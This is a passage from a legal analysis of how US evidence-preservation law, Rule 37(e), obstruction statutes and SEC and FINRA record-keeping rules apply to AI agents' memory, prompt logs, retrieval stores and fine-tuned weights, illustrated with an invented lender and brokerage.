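US federal courts expect a party to preserve relevant material once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, which can be months before anyone files one. Subject to Inquiry lists a claim letter and a cease-and-desist letter as possible triggers. Before then, a company may generally delete what it likes unless another law requires it to keep the material. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), which concerned the accounting firm that shredded papers as its client Enron collapsed. Businesses commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and the court saw nothing wrong with a manager telling staff to follow a valid policy under ordinary circumstances.

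Companies have legitimate reasons to delete records. Storing them costs money, reviewing them for a lawsuit costs far more, and deleted data cannot be stolen. European law forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need it, and in 2024 the FTC faulted the software firm Blackbaud for keeping data years longer than necessary, after a hacker had stolen some of it. K&L Gates' *Litigation Minute* (2026) suggests that businesses may not need to keep exploratory prompts and drafts that inform no business decision. The lender's difficulty is that nobody knew on 1 April, when its agent's notes went into a summary, that the manager's remark might influence a decision ten weeks later.

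Suppose the applicant's lawyer writes to the lender on 20 June, alleging discrimination and threatening to sue. The duty begins no later than that day. It doesn't cover anything the lender deleted in April, unless the lender had earlier warning, such as complaints from the same workforce. The provider's log of the 10 June decision expires on 10 July, so the lender has twenty days from the letter to save it.

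Regulation B, which requires lenders to keep application records for 25 months, complicates this. According to *Rule 37(e) The New Law of Electronic Spoliation*, a court may treat a breach of a separate record-keeping duty as a sign that the loss was intentional, for instance if the party knew of the duty and usually obeyed it. The breach may also persuade a court that the lawsuit was foreseeable if the rule exists to protect people like the person suing. A loan applicant fits that description well. But the committee that drafts the civil rules cautioned in 2015 that a separate duty to keep records does not necessarily mean a party had to keep them for a particular lawsuit. Most people who are refused a loan never sue, and a court that treated every refusal as the start of a lawsuit would put lenders under a permanent litigation hold.

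### Rule 37(e)

Since 2015, Rule 37(e) has set out what federal courts may do when a party loses electronically stored information. It applies only if the party should have preserved the information for the lawsuit and lost it by failing to take reasonable steps. The committee explained that reasonable steps need not be perfect and that judges should allow for a party's resources and experience with litigation.

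The information must also be impossible to restore or replace through further discovery. Digital material often exists in several places, so deleting one copy has no consequences under the rule if another turns up. If all these conditions are met and the judge finds that the loss has harmed the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". These might include paying legal fees, letting the jury hear about the loss, or barring the party from making a particular argument.

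The most severe sanctions require proof that the party acted with "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation". If the court finds such intent, it may presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, instruct the jury that it may or must presume this, or end the case in the other side's favour. Negligence, even gross negligence, is not enough. Some courts used to let juries infer that evidence lost through negligence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but the committee deliberately ended this practice for electronically stored information.

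People rarely admit that they deleted something to hide it, so judges infer intent from the circumstances. Exterro's *FRCP & E-Discovery* describes a 2016 California case, *First Financial Security v. Freedom Equity Group*, in which a company repeatedly failed to produce material despite the court's instructions. The court found that the company's agents had deleted text messages to keep them from the other side.

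### A merged note, a rebuilt index and a retired model

The agent's memory is the easiest of the lender's systems to assess. Suppose the lender still has the old store on 20 June, including the original note and its version history, and a clean-up job deletes it on 1 July. The notes are electronically stored information (ESI), the duty to preserve them had begun, and pausing the job would have taken minutes, so the lender probably failed to take reasonable steps. The merged summary can't replace the note because it doesn't mention the manager. The transcript of the 3 March session could replace almost all of the note, and the manager's testimony could replace part of it. If neither is available, the applicant can no longer find out who was behind the line about the employer, which is serious prejudice.

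K&L Gates expects that courts may find prejudice more readily when AI material is lost, because it can reveal reasoning that final documents leave out. The judge might tell the jury about the deletion, or bar the lender from claiming that the line came from a sound analysis of past loans. But if the lender merely forgot about the clean-up job, the judge could not tell the jury to presume that the note was damaging.

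The lender can comply without freezing the agent's memory, which would stop the agent from writing the notes it needs to do its job. The lender could export a copy on 20 June and then keep the old store each time a merge creates a new one. The log needs more attention. The firm warns that some AI tools overwrite information as people use them, and others preserve it only in audit logs that someone has to switch on.

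Re-indexing a retrieval store usually does less damage. The lender might adopt a newer embedding model and replace the embedding of every passage. As long as the passages survive, an expert with the earlier model can compute the old embeddings again. The damage is greater if staff also replace documents at the same time. If the new store holds only a July edition of the credit policy, it cannot show what the policy was on 10 June, though a copy of the earlier edition in the lender's ordinary files could. A rebuilt store also cannot replace the log of which passages the system fetched that day, because the ranking depends on what else was in the store and how the software was set up.

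Suppose the lender fine-tunes a replacement model in July and deletes the old adapter. Since no court has settled whether weights are ESI, the lender could argue that Rule 37(e) does not apply to them. Deleting them for that reason would be reckless. An adapter with 20 million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 40 megabytes, about as much as a dozen phone photos. If the lender cannot download the adapter, it can ask the provider in writing to keep a copy.

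Someone could try to recreate the adapter from the same transcripts, original model and settings. The result would probably be similar but not identical, because training usually involves some randomness. Nobody could check that the new version treated the employer's staff as the old one had. The old model's recorded decisions might be a better substitute if there are enough of them to compare. Prejudice is also hard to prove, because nobody can now test the lost model to see what the test would have found. The committee left judges free to decide which side must prove prejudice. It would be fair to make the lender prove that the loss did no harm, since it already had the lawyer's letter when it deleted the adapter.

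### Disappearing messages

Courts have already dealt with workplace chat systems that delete messages by default. The best-known cases involve Google, whose internal chat tool erased one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google over its Android app store, and others brought related claims. Google told several hundred employees to preserve evidence but let each decide whether to save their chats.

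Judge James Donato ruled in March 2023 that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to keep them out of the litigation. Google could have saved everyone's chats but chose not to. Donato ordered it to pay legal fees and put off any further sanction. At the end of Epic's trial that December, he told the jurors that they could, but need not, infer that the missing chats would have been unfavourable to Google. The jury found for Epic, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025. Nobody can tell how much the instruction mattered, because the jury also saw a lot of surviving evidence.

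Two other federal judges then criticised Google for the same practice without punishing it. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in internet search, was "taken aback" by its efforts to avoid creating a paper trail. He imposed no sanction because doing so would not have changed his finding on liability, but warned that a company that lets employees decide what to preserve does so at its own peril. Judge Leonie Brinkema reached a similar conclusion in April 2025 in an advertising technology case. A company that loses on the surviving evidence may therefore escape a separate penalty for what it deleted, which weakens the deterrent against deleting records.

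In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2020), a developer of self-driving cars accused its former chief executive, another former employee and their new company, AllRide, of stealing trade secrets. In March 2019 a California court ordered the defendants not to destroy evidence. AllRide nevertheless left on a setting that deleted emails after 90 days, and its staff began using a messaging app that could make messages disappear. Judge Edward Davila found that the defendants had intentionally destroyed evidence and imposed the most severe sanction, striking out their answers and deciding the case against them.

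Timing made AllRide's conduct look worse than Google's. Google had a deletion setting before the lawsuits and failed to change it, while AllRide switched to disappearing messages after a court told it to preserve evidence. The lender would be in a similar position to AllRide if it received the lawyer's letter on 20 June and switched its agent to zero data retention the next day. Choosing zero data retention a year earlier to protect customers' financial details would look much more innocent, although the lender would still have to consider changing the setting once the letter arrived.

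The Justice Department and the FTC responded to these practices in January 2024 by updating their standard preservation letters and document demands to expressly cover collaboration tools and disappearing messages. The agencies described this as a clarification of existing duties, and the Justice Department warned that failing to produce such material could lead to obstruction charges. The agencies had messages between people in mind, but the Justice Department has since addressed AI too. Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the department told prosecutors in December 2026 to ask whether a company's choice of zero data retention was reasonable.

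### The OpenAI preservation order

In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the New York Times and other plaintiffs obtained an order to prevent further deletion of ChatGPT conversations, whereas most disputes about deletion concern material that is already gone. The plaintiffs had learned that OpenAI was deleting a significant volume of conversations, mostly under its usual policy of erasing a chat within 30 days after a user deletes it.

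Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that Wang was concerned the remaining logs might be biased. For example, if people who used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall were more likely to delete their chats, the surviving logs would understate the copying. OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. Wang refused a few days later, reasoning that it was too early to judge whether the order was proportionate, but left OpenAI free to ask again.

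In OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), Brad Lightcap, the company's chief operating officer, objected that the plaintiffs wanted OpenAI to break its privacy promises on the speculation that they might find something useful. The order covered users of the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as most businesses that built on OpenAI's models. Wang clarified on 27 May that it did not cover the Enterprise version. It also did not affect businesses with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to save. OpenAI kept the saved logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. It appealed to the district judge, but the order stayed in force through the summer.

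The two sides then negotiated an end to it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), approved on 9 October, released OpenAI from saving new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already segregated, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about ninety web domains that the publishers had named, most of them apparently small news sites. Both sides kept their ordinary duties under Rule 37(e), so OpenAI was still not generally free to delete logs.

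The privacy objection deserved weight because the order affected very many people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit and had good reason to think their chats were gone. OpenAI said in October that it would not hand over the segregated data "at this time", so those users lost privacy for an uncertain benefit. However, a court can release preserved data later but cannot recover deleted data. Maatman and colleagues conclude that courts will not accept a conflict with privacy law as a sufficient excuse for deletion, and advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users or regions. OpenAI might have obtained a narrower order sooner if it had offered something like the list of domains in May.

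The order did not resolve what had happened before May 2025. In July 2026 the publishers moved for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations after the first lawsuit in December 2023 and continued deleting after Wang's order. They want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million logs, to find that the full logs would have shown substantial copying of their work, and to tell the jury about these findings. OpenAI replied in August that the motion mischaracterises events and rests on routine discovery practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

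Several steps of Rule 37(e) are open to dispute here. OpenAI clearly had a duty to preserve some logs once the New York Times sued it, but the court would have to decide how many. Compressed logs are not lost if OpenAI can decompress them, even if that makes searching slow and expensive. The surviving logs might also replace the missing ones if they are representative, which was Wang's original concern. For deletions after the May order, the publishers also rely on Rule 37(b), which punishes disobedience to a court order and does not require proof of intent to deprive.

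### Information that nobody recorded

Rule 37(e) covers information that a party has lost. Neither the rule nor the ordinary duty to preserve requires anyone to write things down. A manager who gives instructions by telephone is not destroying evidence, and a company may train its staff to write fewer emails, as Google did, even if this looks bad to a judge.

This distinction is harder to apply to AI systems, because even a system that saves nothing must briefly hold text to process it. *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* treated data in a server's working memory as ESI, so the rejected loan applicant could argue that the lender loses ESI whenever a session ends without a log. But the order in that case applied only to new data. The magistrate judge declined to punish the website for failing to save earlier data, because its operators had honestly believed they had no duty to save it.

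The website later lost the whole case by default for a different reason. The court found that its operators had deliberately deleted or altered posts in its user forum, among other things. Those posts were ordinary stored records, and a company has much less excuse for destroying such records than for failing to log what passes through its computers' memory.

If other courts followed *Bunnell*, the lender would probably face no sanction for running its agent without logs before 20 June. After the letter, the applicant's lawyer should promptly ask the lender to start logging, and go to the judge if it refuses. A lender that knows its agent is still applying the disputed line to new applicants would struggle to justify not recording those decisions.

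Sometimes a disclosure rule gives people a practical reason to make a record that no preservation duty requires. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, an environmental group is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert witness is Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard. A research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the documents that Oreskes should read, and she described the tool under oath as a "sieve". When Shell asked for the prompts, the group replied that it had not stored any experimental ones.

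The group argued that an earlier agreement protected its expert's notes and that the assistant had used search terms rather than prompts. Magistrate Judge Farrish rejected both arguments in May 2026. The law firm Dechert explains that the agreement did not clearly cover AI prompts and that Kaurov had used the word "prompts" in a sworn statement. Farrish ordered the group to disclose the prompts or swear that none existed, and warned of sanctions if that statement proved untrue.

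District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld that order in November 2026 and added a second reason. Rule 26 requires an expert's report to contain the basis for the expert's opinions. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that Oliver held that this basis includes the prompts an expert's team used to choose the documents the expert reviewed. The group must comply by 18 December, although nobody kept a complete record of the prompts.

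The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) criticised Farrish's order in June for treating prompts as part of an expert's method, when they could equally resemble keyword searches or conversations with a research assistant. The firm also found little precedent for the order and expected it to invite very detailed demands. The comparison with keyword searches is partly fair, since experts don't usually disclose every search. But an opponent who knows the keywords can repeat the search and get the same documents, while a language model may select different documents the second time. An opponent who doesn't know the prompts also has no good way to find out what the expert never saw.

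A party that leaves required material out of its expert's report risks more than a party that loses ordinary evidence. Under Rule 37(c)(1), the court can exclude the expert's testimony unless the omission was harmless or substantially justified, and the other side does not have to prove intent to hide. The loan applicant's expert therefore has another reason to log every prompt put to the lender's model. Those prompts are the expert's test, so the case for disclosing them is stronger than it was for Oreskes's prompts.

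### When deletion is a crime

Deleting evidence can also be a federal crime. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1519, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, anyone who knowingly alters, destroys, conceals or falsifies "any record, document, or tangible object" with intent to obstruct a federal investigation or another matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction faces up to 20 years in prison. The investigation need not have begun, as long as the person acted in contemplation of one. The applicant's private lawsuit would not be enough by itself, but the statute would cover a lender that destroyed records to obstruct an inquiry it expected from a federal regulator. A neighbouring provision, § 1512(c), covers people who corruptly destroy evidence to keep it out of a federal court proceeding.

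The Supreme Court narrowed § 1519 in *Yates v. United States* (2015). A federal officer had found 72 undersized grouper on John Yates's fishing boat and told him to keep them aside until he reached port. Yates had the crew throw them overboard. Prosecutors charged him with destroying tangible objects, and the Court threw out his conviction by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg, writing for four of the five, concluded that a tangible object under § 1519 must be "one used to record or preserve information". Justice Alito agreed with the result on narrower grounds. The four dissenters thought the term plainly covered fish.

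An agent's notes and logs should count as records or documents without relying on *Yates*, and a server that stores them is an object used to preserve information. It is less clear whether a file of weights qualifies. A prosecutor could argue that the file is a record because it preserves some of what the model learned, and could also rely on the server that stores it. A defendant would reply that a company keeps weights to make decisions, not to record anything, and that judges should read an ambiguous criminal law narrowly. No reported prosecution seems to have tested this.

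Intent would usually matter more than the definition. A scheduled merge that nobody thought about is not obstruction. Retraining is harder to judge, because a lender that discovers its model gives lower scores to one employer's staff ought to fix it, and regulators would want it to. An employee who retrains the model and deletes the old version may be correcting the unfair scoring, hiding it, or both. Keeping a copy of the old weights would let the lender fix the problem without destroying the evidence.

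Section 1519 also punishes false entries, and some courts have treated leaving an important fact out of a report as a way of falsifying it. But it creates no general duty to make a report. If no other law required the lender's agent to note the manager's remark, nobody would have committed a crime by leaving it unrecorded. Financial regulators, however, require some firms to keep records of their business communications, and have fined brokers heavily for letting staff use messaging apps that the firm did not monitor.

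## Do financial books-and-records rules cover it?

Many of those fines came from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Under its rules, firms that trade securities or advise investors must make certain records and keep them for inspection, whether or not anyone is suing. These rules do not apply to the invented lender, which only makes loans, but they would apply to a brokerage that used the same kind of agent.

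Suppose such a brokerage gives its staff a shared AI agent. On 3 March a branch manager types into it that retired clients will buy anything with a high yield, and the agent saves a note. On 1 April a scheduled job merges the note into a summary as "retired clients: suggest high-yield products". On 1 June the firm fine-tunes a model on the agent's transcripts. On 10 June a broker asks the agent for ideas for a retired customer, then recommends a risky bond fund, which the customer buys.

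Discovery depends on what is relevant to a lawsuit, whereas the SEC's rules list categories of records. A firm must keep anything in those categories, even if nobody ever asks for it. The firm can lawfully delete anything outside them, or never write it down, unless it has another reason to preserve it.

### What firms must write down and keep

Rule 17a-3 lists the records a brokerage must create. Its current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, as *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. For every order, the firm must write a memorandum showing the terms, the account, the time it received the order and who is responsible for the account. It must also record most individual customers' income, net worth and investment objectives. If it recommends an investment to a retail customer, it must record all the information it collected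 from and gave the customer under the SEC's rule on acting in customers' best interest.

The list of required records is long, but it includes no general requirement to record the reasons for a decision. The memorandum of the customer's 10 June order must show what the customer bought and when, but it doesn't have to show why the broker suggested a risky bond fund or that an agent was involved in the suggestion.

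Rule 17a-4, published in the eCFR as *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, sets out what a brokerage must keep and for how long. The firm must keep its ledgers for six years, its order memoranda for three, and each version of its compliance manual until three years after it stops using that version. Paragraph (b)(4), which matters most for AI, requires the firm to keep communications it sends or receives "relating to its business as such", including memoranda between offices, for three years.

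Investment advisers have a separate, narrower rule, Rule 204-2. It covers written communications about recommendations and advice, movements of money or securities, orders, and investment performance, according to *How and When SEC Recordkeeping Rules May Apply to AI-Generated Content* (Kumayama, Michael and colleagues). Advisers must keep these communications for five years.

These rules mostly don't cover spoken conversation. SIFMA, the main trade association for US brokerages and asset managers, argues in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers* (2025) that the SEC deliberately left out oral communications. If the branch manager had made the remark over lunch, the firm would not have had to record it.

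### Information in "machine language"

The Securities Exchange Act, the statute behind the brokerage rules, defines "records" broadly. Section 3(a)(37), as published on the government site govinfo, lists items such as correspondence, tapes and discs, and ends with documents and "transcribed information of any type, whether expressed in ordinary or machine language".

Given the reference to machine language, a model's weights can't be left out just because nobody can read them. It is less clear whether weights are documents or transcribed information. To transcribe something normally means to copy it into another form. That fits a passage that a model can repeat word for word, like the song lyrics in the Munich case, but it fits poorly with a tendency to suggest high-yield funds, which the model may have picked up from hundreds of conversations without retaining the wording of any of them.

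Even if the weights are records, the brokerage doesn't have to keep them for that reason alone. Under the Act, the SEC decides by rule which records firms must make and keep, and it doesn't mention models in its lists. The definition matters more for what the SEC could add to those lists later.

An examiner may be able to demand AI material that a brokerage has no duty to keep. Rule 17a-4(j) obliges a brokerage to hand over the records it must keep, and also "any other records" that are open to examination under the Securities Exchange Act. A firm could therefore be free to delete its fine-tuned weights, but have to produce them if it still had them when an examiner asked. This is closer to discovery in litigation than to a duty to keep records, and it gives a cautious firm a reason to delete material early.

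### Is a prompt a communication?

Most of the debate so far has concerned prompts and outputs. According to Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, neither the SEC nor FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokerages under the SEC's oversight, had decided by July 2026 whether these are records.

*AI Prompts and Responses* (Diamond and Sheridan, June 2026) sets out the arguments with an invented case. A compliance officer uses a personal ChatGPT account to draft a procedure for reviewing employees' own securities trades. The firm adopts the draft, which turns out to lack some key elements. FINRA asks who wrote it, and the officer admits to using ChatGPT and not saving the conversation. Whether the firm broke Rule 17a-4 depends on what counts as a communication and what counts as the firm's business "as such".

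The main argument for the firm is that communication happens between people, and the officer was giving commands to software. Firms don't generally treat a legal database search or a spreadsheet formula as a communication, though both are also instructions to a computer. The argument against the firm is that the officer wrote in ordinary sentences, got replies and refined the draft over several exchanges, much as he or she might have with a colleague. The SEC has also tried to keep its record rules neutral about technology.

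Another argument Diamond and Sheridan offer for the SEC is that a prompt goes to the AI company and so indirectly to its employees, who may review some prompts. This isn't very convincing, because few people would say that a firm storing a spreadsheet with a cloud company has written to that company's engineers. The argument would also make the duty depend on whether the model runs on the provider's computers or the firm's own, which has little to do with protecting investors.

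FINRA's guidance on advertising makes firms responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system generates them, so a chatbot's message to a customer is a communication. The guidance doesn't settle how to treat an employee's exchange with a model if no customer sees it.

Kumayama and colleagues, writing for the law firm Skadden in 2024, concluded that an AI-generated meeting summary that is only stored in an application is probably outside both the brokerage and the adviser rules, because nobody has sent or received it. If someone emails the summary to a colleague, the email may be a record. This is a sensible reading of "sent" and "received", but it fits a stored summary better than a prompt, which an employee does send.

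The phrase "business as such" helps firms less. It has been in the rule since 1961 and the SEC has never defined it, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. Diamond and Sheridan suggest that drafting a compliance procedure might be too far removed from trading securities to count. Even if that argument works for the compliance officer, it would not work for the broker on 10 June, who was asking the agent what to sell to a customer.

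The SEC's best argument may be that firms keep records so examiners can find out how they reached their decisions. The officer's conversation with ChatGPT would show how much checking went into the procedure. The firm must already keep the finished procedure as part of its compliance manual, so FINRA would see what was missing from it, but without the conversation it wouldn't see how the omission happened. Diamond and Sheridan warn that staff could hide shortcuts from regulators if firms didn't have to keep these exchanges.

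The rules' purpose can't settle the question alone, though, because recordings of lunch conversations would also help examiners. The SEC has mainly distinguished between writing and speech, and it kept that distinction when workers moved from the telephone to text messages. By that standard, a typed prompt is covered. The word "communications" still slightly favours the firms, since a communication normally needs a recipient. But the question is undecided, so a firm that relies on this point risks breaking the rules. Diamond and Sheridan advise firms with little tolerance for that risk to restrict staff to approved AI tools that save prompts and outputs.

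### The agent's notes and the model's weights

Neither regulator seems to have applied these arguments to an agent's memory or a model's weights, so any answer is an inference from the wording of the rules.

There is a good case for requiring a firm to keep an agent's shared memory as a communication when it carries one employee's instructions to another, even though the agent writes the notes for its own later use and nobody sends them. The case is weaker for a memory that only one employee uses. At the brokerage, the manager's remark went into the shared agent's memory on 3 March, and the agent may have repeated it on 10 June when advising a broker who had never heard it. If the manager had put the same remark in a memorandum to the brokers, the firm would have had to keep it for three years.

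Some notes would fall under other categories, whether or not they are communications. Suppose the customer tells the agent about plans to sell a house next year, and the firm uses this in making a recommendation. The firm must then record that information and keep it for at least six years. If the firm has recorded it only in the agent's memory, the firm must keep that entry or a copy of it, even after the agent replaces it with something newer.

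A firm might keep the supervisory procedures from its compliance manual in a retrieval store and let the agent apply them. When staff replace a document in the store, the firm must keep the old version for another three years.

Fine-tuned weights are hard to fit into any of the main categories. Training a model is not sending a message, and a model's tendency to favour high-yield funds is neither an order nor information from a customer. But if the training transcripts contain communications that Rule 17a-4 covers, fine-tuning a model on them doesn't end the firm's duty to keep them.

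| What the brokerage has | Must it keep it? |
|---|---|
| Memorandum of the customer's order | Yes, for three years, but it need not give reasons |
| Customer's income and investment objectives | Yes, for at least six years |
| Broker's email recommending the fund | Yes, for three years |
| Transcript of the manager's remark to the agent | Disputed |
| Transcript of the broker's request and the agent's reply | Disputed |
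| Agent's note and merged summary | Unclear; more likely because staff share the memory |
| Fine-tuned weights | Almost certainly not |

One narrow provision, SEC Rule 17a-4(e)(8), comes close to covering weights. It applies to the reports brokerages produce to look for unusual activity in customers' accounts. A brokerage must keep each report for 18 months or be able to produce it promptly on request. If its computer system has changed so that it can still produce the report from historical data, but not in its original form, it must explain each system change that affected the report. If the change means it can't reproduce the report at all, it must supply a record of the "parameters" used to generate it.

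The SEC probably had in mind settings such as the size of transaction that triggers an alert. But with a fine-tuned model, the thresholds may not be written down anywhere, and the weights determine which accounts appear in the report. A firm that retrains its monitoring model would have trouble meeting this duty unless it had kept either the old reports or a copy of the old weights.

### The storage test

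Rule 17a-4(f) also requires a brokerage that keeps required records electronically to store them in one of two ways, so that examiners can trust them. The firm can use a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, or it can keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, including who made it where applicable. The trail must contain enough information to re-create the original record. Under either option, the firm must have a backup and be able to download the record in a form people can read.

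An agent's working memory can't use the unerasable format because the agent has to revise its notes. The audit trail is more promising, but a version history like the one in Anthropic's memory stores wouldn't meet a three-year duty, because it may lose older versions after 30 days. A summary that drops the manager's name also fails to preserve the original note unless the audit trail links the two.

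The firm can solve most of this by copying each required note to an ordinary archive as soon as the agent writes it, so that the memory doesn't hold the only copy of a record the firm must keep. Copying at the end of each day would be cheaper but could miss a note that the agent wrote in the morning and replaced in the afternoon.

If an outside company holds a brokerage's required records, Rule 17a-4(i) generally requires that company to file a written promise with the SEC to let examiners see them. If the brokerage can reach the records without the company's help, the company can file a milder promise to help the SEC and not obstruct it. SIFMA reports that some cloud providers refuse to file either promise because they designed their systems so that they can't open customers' records. An AI provider that hosts an agent's memory could face the same requirement, which gives the brokerage another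 reason to keep its own archive.

A model's weights fail for a different reason, which is that an examiner who opened them would see only numbers. The brokerage could easily save them. If it retrained a 40-megabyte adapter every week for three years, the 156 copies would take up about 6 gigabytes, and it could store them all in an unerasable format. If the firm kept an audit trail instead, the trail could show when each training run took place, but not whether the run had altered or erased a particular fact.

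Rule 17a-3 also requires each office to list the people who can explain, without delay, the firm's records and the information in them. Nobody could explain a file of model weights that way. A brokerage therefore can't meet a duty to keep customer information by pointing to a model that has learned it. The storage test rules this out, but only for information the firm was already required to keep.

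### What FINRA suggests

FINRA addressed AI agents in its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025. In the section *GenAI*, FINRA reminds brokerages that existing rules on supervision, communications and record-keeping still apply when they use AI. It also lists practices that firms "may want to consider". One is monitoring prompts and outputs, which "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting". Another is tracking which version of a model the firm used and when.

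FINRA warns that AI agents' long chains of reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace, and that an agent may store sensitive information unintentionally. It says firms might consider how to monitor an agent's access to data and how to track its actions and decisions. It doesn't specify which actions a firm should log or how long to keep the logs, and it doesn't mention agent memory.

Some law firms present these suggestions as duties. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) tells brokerages that they "must preserve the underlying telemetry" showing how a system reached its result, and should treat such logs as records under Rule 17a-4. FINRA's section on AI doesn't impose either duty. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*, goes less far, advising that firms "should implement" monitoring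 of prompts and outputs. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) stays closer to FINRA's text and mostly describes what firms may want to do.

*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a later post by FINRA executive Ruppert, describes AI agents that brokerages are exploring, including some that trade or watch for market manipulation. It carries a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones.

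The stricter advice may still be prudent. Baker Donelson's *FINRA's GenAI Playbook* tells firms to read the oversight report as a preview of examiners' questions. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a brokerage to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business. A firm that lets an agent review trades and keeps no log of its actions would struggle to show that it had such a system. The pressure to keep logs then comes from the duty to supervise, so a firm could satisfy an examiner with logs that omit much of what the agent had in memory.

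Saurack reports that firms are moving towards treating prompts and outputs as records without waiting for a rule. The number of AI agents that firms use makes this more pressing. BNY, for example, has 134 "digital employees", each with its own login credentials and a human manager.

### Fines for missing messages

SIFMA counts more than 90 SEC cases over staff who discussed business on unapproved channels such as personal text messages, with penalties totaling over $2.2 billion. Sidley gives a lower figure, over $1.1 billion in SEC and FINRA penalties since 2022, perhaps because it counts fewer cases.

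Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, criticised this campaign in September 2024. According to SIFMA's summary, they complained that the cases generally revealed no violations beyond the record-keeping failures. SIFMA adds that the SEC gave firms no credit for honest efforts to prevent the problem. The criticism is fair but limited, because a regulator can't easily show what the missing messages contained.

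The SEC has not eased the terms of all its settlements. Bloomberg Law's *SEC, Apex Spar Over Off-Channel Communications Sweep Settlement* (2026) reports that the agency refused to do so for Apex Clearing, a Texas brokerage. Apex told a federal appeals court in March 2026 that other firms had received lighter terms for similar conduct.

In *SEC v. Arete Wealth Management*, a brokerage fought a record-keeping charge instead of settling. Choe and Patrone (2026) report in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that the SEC accuses Arete's brokers of selling shares in an oil and gas venture that proved to be a fraud, and of using text messages to conceal their sales pitches. Arete itself faced only the record-keeping charge. It argued that the phrase "business as such" was too vague to enforce, and that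 some of the messages, which concerned outside sales and compliance, did not relate to its securities business.

The judge rejected Arete's challenge on 26 February 2026, observing that "as of now, the rules say what they say". The commissioners' dissatisfaction with the rule made no difference. The judge did dismiss some claims about unapproved messaging, according to *Arete Wealth, GC Can't Slip SEC Claims In Offering Fraud Suit* (Perera, 2026). The ruling came at an early stage and doesn't bind other courts, but a firm now takes a greater risk if it deletes its compliance officer's prompts on the theory that compliance isn't part of the business.

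It is also a counterexample to the complaint that these cases are only about paperwork. If the allegations are true, the brokers moved to text messages because the firm did not keep text messages. A broker with something to hide could use an unmonitored AI agent for the same reason.

Diamond and Sheridan think the current SEC is unlikely to seek large fines from firms that don't save their prompts, though a later administration might. The SEC may also change the rules first. Its 2026 agenda included proposals on brokerage and adviser records. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that they were due in October. One would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such". Sidley notes that the SEC labelled both proposals "deregulatory", which suggests it intends to narrow the duties. The SEC had apparently published neither by late November.

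SIFMA has asked the SEC to exclude from the rules "any inputs into and outputs from any artificial intelligence platforms or tools", on the ground that these are not communications between people. It also wants the rules to exclude text that staff enter into shared online tools, and to protect firms that have reasonable policies even if some records go missing. SIFMA argues that saving everything costs a great deal and does little for investors. It adds that, with these changes, firms would still have to supervise their staff and could keep more records than the rules require.

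The exclusion would settle the argument over prompts in the firms' favour. SIFMA's draft also covers messages to customers only when they come from someone who has to register with the brokerage under industry rules. An AI agent doesn't register, so on a literal reading the firm would not have to keep what the agent told a customer, although FINRA's own rules on communications with the public might still apply. This would matter soon, because Morgan Stanley planned in the summer of 2026 to test assistants that talk to wealth management clients at all hours. If one of them recommended the risky bond fund to a customer, the record of that conversation could be the only evidence of what the customer was told.

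## Can accounts and taxes be audited when the reasons for a figure sit in a model?

The brokerage rules list the records a firm must keep, whereas financial auditors start with a figure in a company's accounts and look for evidence to support it. If the invented lender's shares trade on a stock exchange, an outside auditor must examine its accounts every year under the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. One figure in those accounts is the loss reserve, which the lender subtracts from the value of its loans to allow for borrowers who won't repay. If a model produced the reserve, the auditor may have to judge it when nobody can explain why the model arrived at that amount.

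### What the auditor and the company must have

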